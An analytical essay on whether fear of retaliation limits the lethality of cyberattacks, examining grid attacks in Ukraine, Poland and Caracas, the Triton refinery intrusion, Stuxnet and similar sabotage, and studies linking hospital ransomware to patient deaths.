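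Investigators disagreed about which Russian organisation was responsible. CERT Polska traced the servers and routers used in the attack to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, which analysts link to the FSB, Russia's security service. Nobody had publicly tied that group to a destructive attack before. ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Sandworm, which is part of the GRU. According to The Hacker News, ESET relied on similarities in tactics and on Sandworm's past interest in energy companies, and acknowledged that another group might have done the preparatory work. CERT Polska found the similarities to Sandworm's earlier tools too general to establish whether Sandworm took part.

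Both answers point to the Russian government, so the dispute hardly changes which government Poland would hold responsible. An AI language model had probably written much of the wiper used at the manufacturing company, and CERT Polska could not use the code to identify the attacker because it had no distinctive features. Coding style is one of the clues investigators rely on, and they may lose it as more attackers use models to write their code.

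### Caracas, 3 January 2026

Five days later, parts of Caracas lost power while American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said that "a certain expertise" had turned off the lights. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had contributed to the operation. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, unnamed officials later told the New York Times that hackers had cut the power and could restore it within minutes. Some neighbourhoods near the base where the troops seized Maduro had no power for up to 36 hours.

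Reporters and experts saw bullet holes, wrecked equipment and leaking oil in videos and photographs from at least three Venezuelan substations. Specialists interviewed for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) thought this damage could explain the outages without any hacking. Venezuela's government blamed missiles. When the article appeared, the Pentagon and Cyber Command had not confirmed that a cyberattack caused the blackout. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, confirmed where the damaged substations were and reported no civilian harm.

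Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* collected arguments that hacking caused the power cut. The lights went out at once, without the flicker of an ordinary failure, and only in areas where troops were operating. Several substations were working again within two hours. "If they bombed it, it wouldn't come back on right away," said Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer. But J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand.

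Hacking and gunfire probably both caused power cuts during the raid, in different places. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, told CyberScoop that a few areas got their power back within minutes, which hacking would explain, while others were dark for a couple of hours. The state power company may not have the data to determine the cause, and the United States has no reason to publish what it knows. Venezuelans had already disagreed about the cause of blackouts in 2019, which Maduro blamed on American hackers and his opponents blamed on years of neglect.

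If the officials are right that power was restored quickly, Caracas is the clearest example of an attacker deliberately keeping a blackout short. The motive may have been purely military, since troops needed only a few hours of darkness and did not need to ruin the grid. The attackers also shot up substations in the same operation, so any care they took with the hacking did not extend to the rest of the attack.

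### How governments responded

Ukraine blamed Russia's security services soon after the 2015 blackout, and President Petro Poroshenko did so again after the one in 2016. The United States sent investigators after the first blackout, but ICS-CERT did not name a culprit in its alert. The European Union took until July 2020 to sanction the GRU centre behind Sandworm, citing both grid attacks among its reasons. That October, the US Justice Department announced charges against six GRU officers over these attacks and several others, including NotPetya.

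None of these governments used force over the blackouts, but this is only weak evidence for the restraint pattern. Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces in its east and had strong reasons to avoid a wider war with a much stronger neighbour, so it might have held back just as firmly after a missile strike. The United States and the European Union had lost no electricity themselves. After February 2022, Ukraine was fighting a full-scale war against Russia, and nobody can separate a response to hacking from the rest of that war.

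Poland is a better test because it was at peace and belongs to NATO. It publicly identified the hackers' infrastructure, published two unusually detailed reports and did not respond with force. But the attack failed, and no Polish customer lost heat or electricity. All three views of restraint would predict a mild response to a failed attack, so the case provides little evidence for one over the others. The Venezuelan case can't test them either, since any response to the blackout would have been part of the response to the president's capture.

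### Did the attackers hold back?

Russia is unlikely to be restraining its hackers out of concern for civilians, given its missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's energy system. In January 2026 these attacks left more than a million people in Kyiv without electricity as the temperature fell to -18°C, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Cold war* (2026). On 22 January about 2,600 high-rise buildings still had no heating, and as many as 600,000 people may have left the city (DW).

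The comparison is weaker for 2015 and 2016, when Russia wasn't yet bombing Ukraine's power stations and denied that its army was fighting there. Moscow may then have wanted blackouts that were frightening but small enough to deny. Yet the attackers sabotaged the repairs in 2015 and targeted the relays in 2016. The attack in Poland is also hard to reconcile with deliberate restraint. Fear of NATO would have given Russia a strong reason to be careful there, but the attackers still tried to shut off heat in a snowstorm. The remaining evidence that attackers chose to hold back is modest: the undamaged controllers in Lviv, the halted turbine in Poland and whatever hackers did in Caracas. It suggests that attackers have not used every means of doing harm, but it doesn't show that they wanted nobody to die.

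The difficulty of causing lasting outages explains more of the record than restraint does. Breaking in was sometimes easy, as in Poland, where many of the damaged devices still had their default passwords. Keeping the power or heat off was much harder, because engineers could close breakers by hand or reload a controller from a backup, and the Polish grid had enough spare capacity to lose 30 sites. None of these defences relied on the attackers' restraint, but they do require staff who know how to run the system without its computers, which is why SANS worried about more automated companies.

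Luck mattered most in Ukraine in 2016, because the attackers had made a coding error, which they could correct before trying again. It mattered less in Poland, because defenders had prepared decoy files and backups in advance.

On balance, the grid attacks give little support to the idea that fear of retaliation has kept deaths rare. In Ukraine and Poland, engineers and sturdy equipment seem to have provided most of the protection, and more skilful attackers could get past both. The victims have so far had to respond only to a few hours without electricity, not to the long winter blackout that the attackers of 2016 may have been trying to cause.

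## Triton and other intrusions aimed at machinery

An attack on a refinery can kill people directly, because refineries hold flammable and poisonous material at high temperature and pressure, whereas blackouts mostly kill indirectly, through cold or failed equipment. In 2017 hackers broke into the computers meant to prevent an explosion at a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Faults in their malware, now called Triton, led to their discovery before anyone was hurt.

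### What a safety instrumented system does

A refinery's main control system adjusts valves and burners under operators' supervision. A separate safety instrumented system stops the process by closing valves or cutting off fuel when it detects dangerous readings, such as excessive pressure. The Saudi refinery used Triconex safety controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. These controllers act without human approval, according to a 2019 E&E News investigation of the case.

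If hackers disable a plant's safety controller, the plant keeps running normally, and the danger comes when something else goes wrong, such as a valve sticking. Suppose a plant has a dangerous fault once every ten years, and its safety system fails to deal with one such fault in a hundred. The plant should then have a serious accident about once in a thousand years. Without the safety system, it should have one every ten years, unless an operator or another safeguard steps in. Hackers who also control the valves and burners can cause the fault themselves instead of waiting for one. Nathan Brubaker, an analyst at Mandiant, described both routes to Dark Reading in 2020.

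Most plants also have other protection. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, lists pressure relief valves, barriers that contain spills, and safety circuits built from relays, which are harder to hack. Disabling the Saudi controllers might therefore not have caused a disaster. But the hackers reached controllers that monitored burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. E&E News compares the worst case to the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people.

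### The attack on Petro Rabigh

The refinery belongs to Petro Rabigh, a company on the Red Sea coast that Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical founded together. Hackers were in its office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) of the attack. The laboratory and E&E News attribute the break-in to a badly configured firewall, while the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) attributes it to phishing. According to MITRE, Mandiant found that the hackers had spent at least a year in the office network before they reached the safety system, so they may have arrived earlier than May 2017.

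By the end of May the hackers had used stolen passwords to reach an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. Each controller had a physical key that staff were supposed to turn to "program" only when changing the code. Some controllers were still set to "program", and only those would accept the malware.

On 2 June the hackers installed an early version of Triton on one controller. Within minutes it shut down part of the plant. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The company attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after seven days. The hackers kept their access for another two months.

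The attackers came back with a version of the malware customised for that model of controller, and it spread to six controllers. The refinery shut down again at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August. The controllers have several processors that check one another's code, and the check had failed. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens.

This time the stoppage lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory says the whole facility stopped and puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. That seems far too low for a full stoppage, because Petro Rabigh sold more than $9 billion a year and $938,000 is less than an hour's sales. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the gap.

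The second shutdown led engineers to search more widely, and they found unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Saudi Aramco sent a team led by Julian Gutmanis, an Australian security contractor. At first nobody could rule out a malicious employee. The team then found the Triton files, along with a lot of other malware. When the hackers realised they had been spotted, they deleted their tools from the workstations, but they tried to keep their access by diverting the login codes the company sent to its staff. Some weeks later they broke into a file server to find out how the refinery had handled the shutdown.

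Outsiders heard little of this. On 14 August a Saudi financial news site reported that Petro Rabigh had fixed a "brief outage". Mandiant's parent company, FireEye, described the malware publicly in December without naming the plant.

### Iran first, then Russia

If the refinery had exploded, many people would have suspected Iran first. Iran was Saudi Arabia's main rival, and suspected Iranian hackers had wiped tens of thousands of Saudi Aramco's computers in 2012. FireEye's investigators also found signs that a group linked to the Iranian government had probed Petro Rabigh's networks. Russia had no obvious motive. Its relations with Saudi Arabia were improving, and King Salman met President Putin in Moscow two months after Triton's discovery.

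Some early clues pointed to Moscow, but in late 2017 they were too weak for a confident judgement. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018), published fourteen months after the second shutdown, expressed high confidence that the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state-owned institute in Moscow, had supported the intrusion. Someone with ties to the institute had apparently tested the hackers' tools, one of them less than a week before the hackers used it at the refinery. An internet address registered to the institute had been used in the operation and to look up news about Triton. The hackers' working hours also fitted Moscow time.

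FireEye had no specific evidence that the institute wrote Triton itself. It also couldn't rule out that employees had acted without permission, although it thought this highly unlikely. Later accounts dropped these caveats. The MITRE paper says Mandiant had high confidence that the institute developed the malware, which goes further than FireEye did. The Treasury's announcement states as fact that the institute built it. American officials may have had secret evidence for this, but readers can't check it.

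Investigators in 2017 had intact controllers and a network that the hackers were still using. A deadly explosion could have destroyed some of that evidence, and it might even have been mistaken for an industrial accident, as the June shutdown had been for a mechanical fault.

### Killing people or gaining the means to

In 2018 Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, called Triton the first malware "specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek's *US Charges Russian Hackers Over Infamous Triton, Havex Cyberattacks on Energy Sector*. He also said in an interview, quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, that whoever designed it "was intending to kill people".

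The best argument for his reading is that the hackers did more work than a shutdown required. According to Tripwire's summary of FireEye's findings, they already had access to the control system and could have stopped the plant from there. But they went on to the safety controllers, which FireEye thought was meant to cause as much damage as possible.

Mandiant was more cautious about what the hackers were doing at the time. In a passage reproduced by Security Affairs, it said with moderate confidence that the attacker "was developing the capability to cause physical damage" and had shut the plant down by mistake. Sources told E&E News that the hackers had meant to stay in the controllers and wait for the right moment.

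American prosecutors' allegations partly fit both readings. The prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, with attempting to damage an energy facility, not with attempting to kill anyone. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes his techniques as "designed to enable future physical damage". No court has heard the evidence.

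Calling this an attempt to kill would require evidence that the hackers tried to create a dangerous condition, or that they meant to leave the plant unprotected until one arose. The published accounts describe neither. Both shutdowns happened because the malware failed soon after the hackers installed it. The evidence therefore fits better with preparing the means for a possible later attack. Russia may have wanted those means for a future conflict, which is how American intelligence officials explain its intrusions into American infrastructure. The refinery may also have been a convenient place to practise. Lee's description fits the tool, whose most obvious use is to let an accident happen, but a government can build such a tool before deciding whether to use it.

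This is not very reassuring, because the hackers were experimenting on the safety equipment of a working refinery. They knew, or should have known, that their first attempt had shut part of it down, and they tried again. With a different bug, the controllers might have stopped protecting the plant without shutting it down. A routine fault could then have killed workers even though nobody in Moscow had ordered an attack. Fear of retaliation may keep a government from ordering an attack, but it does much less to prevent this kind of accident.

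### The response to a near miss

Saudi Arabia has not publicly retaliated against anyone for Triton. The public response came from the United States, whose Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute on 23 October 2020, more than three years after the second shutdown. Orrick's *OFAC sanctions Russian government research institution connected to malware* (2020) explains that the sanctions froze any property the institute had under American jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from doing business with it. The institute, a Moscow laboratory that works for the Russian military, probably had little American property or business to lose.

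A grand jury indicted Gladkikh in June 2021, but the Justice Department kept the indictment sealed until 24 March 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, and three days before the unsealing President Biden had warned American companies about Russian cyberattacks, according to SpaceWar. The wider conflict probably influenced the timing. The United States also offered a reward of up to $10 million for information, and a week later it imposed sanctions on Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders. John Hultquist of Mandiant told SecurityWeek that such charges are a warning to people in these programmes that they "won't be able to leave Russia anytime soon".

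The United States also had a grievance by then, because prosecutors say the same conspirators tried and failed in 2018 to hack an American company that ran similar refineries. Exposure and sanctions don't seem to have stopped the institute. On the day prosecutors unsealed the charges, the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the institute was still targeting energy companies around the world.

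This mild response is weak evidence of how governments would react to a successful attack. People usually judge a drunk driver who gets home safely much less harshly than one who kills a child, even if both took the same risk. Governments may treat hackers the same way. Triton killed no one, and for months most people did not know which plant the hackers had hit, so officials could take their time. An explosion that killed 15 workers would have put the Saudi government under immediate pressure to explain what had happened and respond.

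A government planning a similar operation can learn from Triton that preparing one has few consequences. It might wrongly assume that the same is true of carrying one out, which Triton gives no evidence about.

Deaths might still not have led to war. Saudi Arabia was very unlikely to bomb Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Iran was a more plausible target, but there is some evidence that Saudi Arabia would have been cautious there too. In September 2019 drones and missiles struck the Abqaiq oil plant and briefly halved the country's oil output. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, but neither launched an open military strike in return. This suggests that Saudi restraint after attacks on the oil industry wasn't limited to cyberattacks. Nobody was reported killed at Abqaiq, however, so the case doesn't show how Saudi Arabia would have responded to deaths.

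### Attacks that broke equipment

Triton caused no damage, but a few other intrusions have. The best known is Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010. It could spread to isolated networks through removable drives. At Iran's Natanz plant, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings.

The damage from Stuxnet is well established, but its extent is an estimate. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded from inspectors' counts in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. These machines often broke down anyway, so Stuxnet could have destroyed fewer. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that year to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Nobody is known to have died.

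The German security researcher Ralph Langner argued in 2013 that Stuxnet's makers could have wrecked far more centrifuges at once but chose slow damage that would look like poor engineering. If he is right, they held back mainly to stay hidden. He also found that an early version of Stuxnet interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. Triton was therefore not the first malware to tamper with protective equipment, although a broken centrifuge is much less dangerous to people than a burning refinery.

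Iran did not use force over Stuxnet. It spent more on its own hackers, and many analysts see the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco and a long series of attacks on American banks' websites as partly a reply. Iran may have reacted differently to killings. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel and the United States. In February 2012 bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. If Israel was right, Iran responded to the killings with bombs, though it had not used force over Stuxnet. That fits the harm view, but it fits the method view equally well, because the scientists' killers had used bombs and guns.

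The German steel mill case is much less certain. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported in 2014 that hackers had used targeted emails to enter a mill's office network and then its production network. Controls began to fail, and staff couldn't shut down a blast furnace properly, which caused massive damage. A furnace in that state could easily have hurt someone, although the agency mentioned no injuries. The agency did not name the mill, the date or a culprit, and nobody has independently confirmed the story. It is also unclear whether the hackers meant to damage the furnace. Germany announced no retaliation, but it had named no attacker to retaliate against.

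On 27 June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steel companies, including Khuzestan Steel. It published what looked like security camera footage from inside a steelworks, in which workers leave the area and then a machine pours out molten steel and starts a fire. The group said it had acted carefully to protect innocent people.

The footage gives that claim some support, since the spill starts after the workers have gone. But the attackers chose which footage to release, and one camera can't show everyone nearby. The footage also shows people fighting the fire with hoses, so the attack put somebody at risk even if it hurt no one. The extent of the damage is disputed. Khuzestan Steel stopped production for a time, but its chief executive said the company had foiled the attack and prevented damage to its production lines. Israeli media suggested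 that Israel was responsible, but its government has never confirmed this.

Iran did not openly answer with force. A few weeks later, hackers disrupted the Albanian government's websites and services, in the operations that led Albania to expel Iran's diplomats. Microsoft, which helped Albania investigate, concluded that Iran was retaliating for cyberattacks it blamed on Israel and an Iranian opposition group based in Albania. The hackers' logo showed an eagle attacking Predatory Sparrow's emblem. If Microsoft is right, Iran answered the sabotage of its industry by hacking a country with no known part in the steelworks attack.

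## Hospital ransomware and deaths from delayed care

Ransomware attacks on hospitals have very probably contributed to deaths, and no government has responded to those deaths with force. How much this counts against the harm view depends on how strong the evidence for the deaths is and why governments reacted so mildly.

### How locked computers harm patients

When ransomware encrypts a hospital's files, staff go back to pen and paper, often without a record of a patient's allergies, earlier scans or drug doses. The laboratory may still be able to test blood but have no quick way to send results to the ward. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from 59 studies and 184 Reddit posts. In one case, results from a test for heart attacks came back four hours late. Cancer patients lost radiotherapy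 partway through treatment, and doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. The Reddit accounts are anonymous and hard to check, but they may reveal problems that hospitals would rather not publish. Some staff wrote that their hospitals had discouraged them from reporting problems and that they feared losing their jobs.

Straw and colleagues identify two groups of patients at particular risk. People with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries can die if treatment comes minutes or hours late. People with cancer or diabetes depend on digital equipment for routine care and can get worse quickly without it.

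A hospital that cannot cope may divert ambulances to other hospitals. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper on American hospitals, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that attacked hospitals treated 26 percent fewer patients who arrived by ambulance. Revenue from outpatient imaging, such as X-rays, fell by 44 percent in the first week. Patient numbers usually recovered within two to three weeks. These are averages, and many attacks caused little or no disruption.

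The diverted patients crowd nearby hospitals. In May 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego health system with four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that the ransomware had not hit. Compared with the four weeks before the attack, ambulance arrivals rose from 1,741 to 2,354, and the typical wait for a treatment room rose from 21 to 31 minutes. The number of patients who left before a clinician saw them rose from 158 to 360.

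Those departments coped better with the most urgent cases. They diagnosed 47 strokes during the attack, up from 22, but stroke patients did not wait longer for scans or clot-dissolving drugs. The study did not measure deaths, and it had no comparison group, so another change in San Diego that month could explain part of the rise. Rural patients have fewer alternatives. Straw and colleagues cite research finding that attacked rural hospitals were four to seven times as far from the nearest unattacked hospital as attacked urban ones were, in both distance and travel time.

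### Three deaths and the standards of proof

On 10 September 2020 ransomware disabled computers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, and the hospital could not admit a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. An ambulance took her to Wuppertal instead. According to The Local, her treatment began an hour late and she died shortly afterwards. Prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation within about a week (Hackett, 2020). Newspapers around the world described her death as the first from a cyberattack.

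The prosecutors concluded that her illness alone had killed her. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome," Markus Hartmann, the chief public prosecutor in Cologne, told Wired UK. The correction got less attention than the original story. Pressman (2020) noted in *Fact check* that Microsoft had cited the death in a blog post days earlier as an example of the danger of cyberattacks.

The Alabama case never reached a finding. Teiranni Kidd gave birth to her daughter, Nicko Silar, at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile on 17 July 2019, during a ransomware attack. The baby had severe brain injuries and died nine months later, according to AP (2021). Kidd sued the hospital, alleging that the outage kept staff from seeing that the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck, that the baby was in distress, and that a caesarean was needed. According to HIPAA Journal, she also said she would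 have gone to another hospital if Springhill had told her about the attack.

According to AP's *Suit blames baby’s death on cyberattack at Alabama hospital*, the hospital argued that any blame lay with the doctor, who knew about the attack, and the doctor denied harming the baby. The parties agreed to settle in April 2024, but a month later Kidd told the court that the hospital had refused to pay, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A settlement does not establish what caused a death. To win at trial, Kidd would have had to persuade a jury that the hospital was at fault, but the jury would not have decided whether the hackers were criminally responsible.

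The first official confirmation that a ransomware attack had contributed to a patient's death came from London. After the Russian-speaking gang Qilin attacked the pathology provider Synnovis in June 2024, two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, including operations. A year later, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a patient had died and listed the patient's delayed blood test as one of "a number of contributing factors" that its safety investigation had found. Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reports that the trust withheld the patient's age and the date of death.

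The Synnovis finding is firmer than the others in one respect, because the hospital itself made it after reviewing the patient's care. But hospitals carry out such reviews mainly to improve safety, and naming a contributing factor does not mean that the patient would have lived without it. Later accounts have made the finding sound stronger. For example, ICT&health titled its 2026 interview with the hospital's chief information officer *What did the NHS learn after a cyberattack killed a patient?*

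The counts of nonfatal harm after Synnovis also changed. In November 2024 the local health board reported five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of serious harm. By January 2025 NHS data showed two severe cases and eleven moderate ones, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* later put the total at 170. A government that wanted to respond in the first weeks would have known little about how badly the attack had hurt people.

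### Death rates in attacked hospitals

Individual cases rarely show whether a patient would otherwise have lived, so researchers also compare death rates across many patients. The best such study, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), examines attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. It uses records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance, which mainly covers people over 65.

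The researchers studied patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. An attacked hospital admits fewer patients and may turn away the sickest, which would skew a simple comparison of death rates before and during the attack. They compared these patients with those whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks, then made the same comparison, over the same dates, at similar hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. The estimated effect of the attack is the difference in death rates at the attacked hospitals minus the difference at the others. This assumes that death rates in both groups of hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the attack, which is plausible because nothing the researchers measured about a hospital predicted when it would be attacked.

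Patients caught in a ransomware attack were 34 to 38 percent more likely to die in hospital, according to the abstract of a paper by Neprash and colleagues, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The paper's appendix puts the absolute increase at 1.27 percentage points, against an average death rate of 3.74 percent.

Suppose 1,000 such patients are in hospital when an attack begins. At the average rate, about 37 of them would die there anyway. The attack adds about 13 deaths, which raises the relative risk by about a third. Each patient's absolute risk rises by little more than one in a hundred, and about 950 of the 1,000 still leave hospital alive. On a ward with 30 patients, the attack would cause less than half an extra death on average, so the nurses might notice nothing unusual.

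Even the relative increase depends on which death rate is used as the baseline. Patients in hospital on any given day are sicker than the average admission, because sicker patients stay longer. At the unattacked hospitals, the death rate was about 2.8 percentage points higher among patients still in hospital on the attack date than among those whose stay had already ended. Their usual death rate was therefore probably around 6 percent, so 13 extra deaths per 1,000 would be a rise of about a fifth.

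The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. When the researchers left out the two largest attacks, the estimate fell only slightly, to 11.5 per 1,000, but was no longer statistically significant. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, the result was similar, at 14 per 1,000. The working paper's estimate was only 7.7 per 1,000 with its main comparison group, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on which hospitals are used for comparison.

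A more serious reason for doubt is that the working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. If attacks killed people who would otherwise have lived for years, those deaths should appear in the 30-day count too. They may be too few to detect there, since more people die over a month and the numbers vary more. Attacks may also have hastened deaths that were only days or weeks away, or kept dying patients in hospital who would normally have gone home or to a hospice. Straw and colleagues describe a clinician who needed six hours to arrange comfort care and morphine for a patient, which makes such delays believable. The published increase in hospital deaths is therefore good evidence of harm, but weaker evidence of how many years of life were lost.

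Neprash and colleagues estimated that attacks had killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, according to Straw and colleagues. That is about one death a month, and it implies that roughly 5,400 patients were in hospital when the attacks happened. If the same margin of error applies, the true number of deaths could be from about 20 to 115. The count leaves out younger people and anyone with other insurance. It also covers a small part of American health care, since attackers hit only 163 of 4,531 general hospitals in those years, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. In 2026, Neprash began a further study of rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients, according to McDill (2026) in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*.

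### Studies that found no rise

The same Medicare data show no clear rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. The estimate for patients already in those hospitals is 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000, though the margin of error includes zero. But neighbouring hospitals have far more patients than the attacked ones, so a rise too small to detect could still mean many deaths. Hospital records would also miss anyone who died in an ambulance on the longer journey to a neighbouring hospital.

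One study of neighbouring hospitals, by Pham and colleagues, did find a large effect. According to Straw and colleagues, it found that the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent during an attack. The drop is alarming, but such arrests are rare, so a few patients could have changed the result greatly. For example, a single survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5 percent.

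The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected 34 hospital trusts in England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients that week, but had no more deaths in their emergency departments than other trusts. A researcher had limited the damage by stopping the malware from spreading on the first day. The study counted only deaths in emergency departments, not on the wards, where the American study found the increase. Its margin of error allowed for about 0.1 extra deaths per trust per day, or roughly 20 across the infected trusts over the week.

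In a contrary finding, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reported that hospitals more affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. But cyberattacks were not the study's main subject, and the effect looks too large for WannaCry to have caused it. If the index average is 100, as is usual, a 7 percent rise over the whole year would require deaths in the week of the attack to reach several times their normal level. A likelier explanation is that hospitals with outdated computers had other problems too.

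These studies make it very likely that ransomware has contributed to some deaths, probably dozens in the United States alone. They also show why nobody can list the people who died. The working paper counts 74 attacks on American hospitals, so the estimate comes to about one extra Medicare death per attack.

### Criminals and the North Korean exception

One explanation for the mild response is that most of the attackers are criminals, whom governments normally leave to the police. Germany, for example, responded to Düsseldorf by opening a criminal investigation. But this can be only part of the reason, because the two known military responses to hacking both hit non-state groups. Where the criminals live matters at least as much. Many ransomware gangs operate from Russia, and bombing them would mean bombing a nuclear power. In July 2021 President Biden told President Putin that he expected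 Russia to act against such gangs even when the Russian state had not sponsored them, but he did not treat their crimes as Russian attacks.

North Korea is a better test case, because the American government has directly blamed it for attacks on hospitals. In July 2022 the FBI and other agencies said hackers working for North Korea had been using ransomware called Maui against American health organisations since at least May 2021. The malware locked servers that held medical records and ran diagnostic and imaging services. A hospital in Kansas paid about $100,000 to get its systems back. In 2024 a grand jury indicted Rim Jong Hyok, whom prosecutors accused of working for North Korea's military intelligence agency. They said the hackers had funded spying on defence companies and government agencies with ransom money.

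The United States recovered about half a million dollars in ransom payments and laundered money, charged Rim with conspiracy to hack computers and launder money, and offered up to $10 million for information about him. It responds in much the same way when criminal gangs attack hospitals, even though a state was behind these attacks. This is evidence against the idea that governments hold back only because the attackers are criminals.

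The Rim case is much weaker evidence about deaths, since the public charges did not accuse Rim of killing anyone. The lack of a known victim is unsurprising. If 50 patients were in a hospital when an attack began, the Medicare estimate would predict less than one extra death, and no investigator could have identified which patient died because of the attack. North Korea also has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate parts of Seoul, so the United States would have been cautious even with better evidence.

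WannaCry produced a similar response on a larger scale. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, said the disruption to British health care had put lives at risk, but that Washington had few ways left to pressure North Korea. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer. Neither government used force, even though the attack had caused hospitals to turn ambulances away. However, the attack had spread indiscriminately around the world, and British officials had no reports of harm to patients.

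### No intent to kill

Ransomware gangs want money, and a patient's death only brings them police attention. In the Düsseldorf attack, the hackers addressed their ransom note to the university rather than its hospital. When police told the hackers that they had put patients in danger, the hackers handed over the decryption key without payment. This does not look like an attempt to kill anyone.

Not every gang deserves this defence. Hospitals attract gangs partly because danger to patients presses managers to pay, which is why the American Hospital Association calls such attacks "threat-to-life" crimes. Qilin demanded $50 million from Synnovis and refused to accept responsibility for the harm to patients, according to Claims Journal. The gang also suggested that the attack was justified retaliation for Britain's part in unspecified wars. It may have invented that excuse afterwards, but anyone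 who attacks a large city's blood-testing service can foresee that patients may suffer.

A case from outside cyberspace suggests that lack of intent restrains governments. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators traced the launcher to a Russian military brigade, whose missile was probably fired by people who mistook the airliner for a military plane. The Netherlands lost 196 citizens and responded with sanctions and criminal trials rather than force, even though the deaths were direct and many of the victims' names were public within days. Russia's strength must also have mattered, but the case shows that a government can hold back after an unintended mass killing even when no hacking is involved. The mild response to hospital deaths can therefore be explained without the special leniency toward hacking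 that the method view implies.

### Proof that comes late

The Synnovis finding took a year, and the Medicare study appeared more than four years after the last attack it covers. A government that uses force so long after an attack has a harder time arguing that it is acting in self-defense rather than revenge.

Düsseldorf is the best test of this explanation because the accusation came quickly. For two months in 2020, many people believed that hackers had killed a patient. German officials had also linked the ransomware to a group that, according to private security firms, was in Russia. Germany still treated the case as a police matter and did not threaten anyone with force, so faster proof alone would probably not have changed the response to the other cases. But the case involved only one death, the suspects were criminals, and prosecutors had said from the start that they were still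 investigating why the patient died. Germany's restraint also turned out wise, because the accusation was wrong.

### Victims known only as a number

Most of the people whom ransomware has killed are known only through statistical estimates. No one can say which patients in the estimate of 69 to 76 Medicare deaths would have survived without the attacks. Families may believe that a relative died of pneumonia or heart failure, and they may be partly right. A president who wanted to retaliate for these deaths could not name the victims or attend their funerals.

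Nicko Silar's case shows that a named victim is not enough either. Her death was widely publicized, but her mother sued the hospital, not the hackers. A family can sue a hospital in Alabama but has little chance of recovering anything from a gang abroad. After the Synnovis attack, some of the public criticism was also aimed at the organizations that had been hacked. Digital Health News reported that two-factor authentication, a second check when someone logs in, could have prevented the attack, and experts called for an inquiry into the health service's security. Such criticism may be fair, but it makes a death look like a failure of hospital management that better security would fix.

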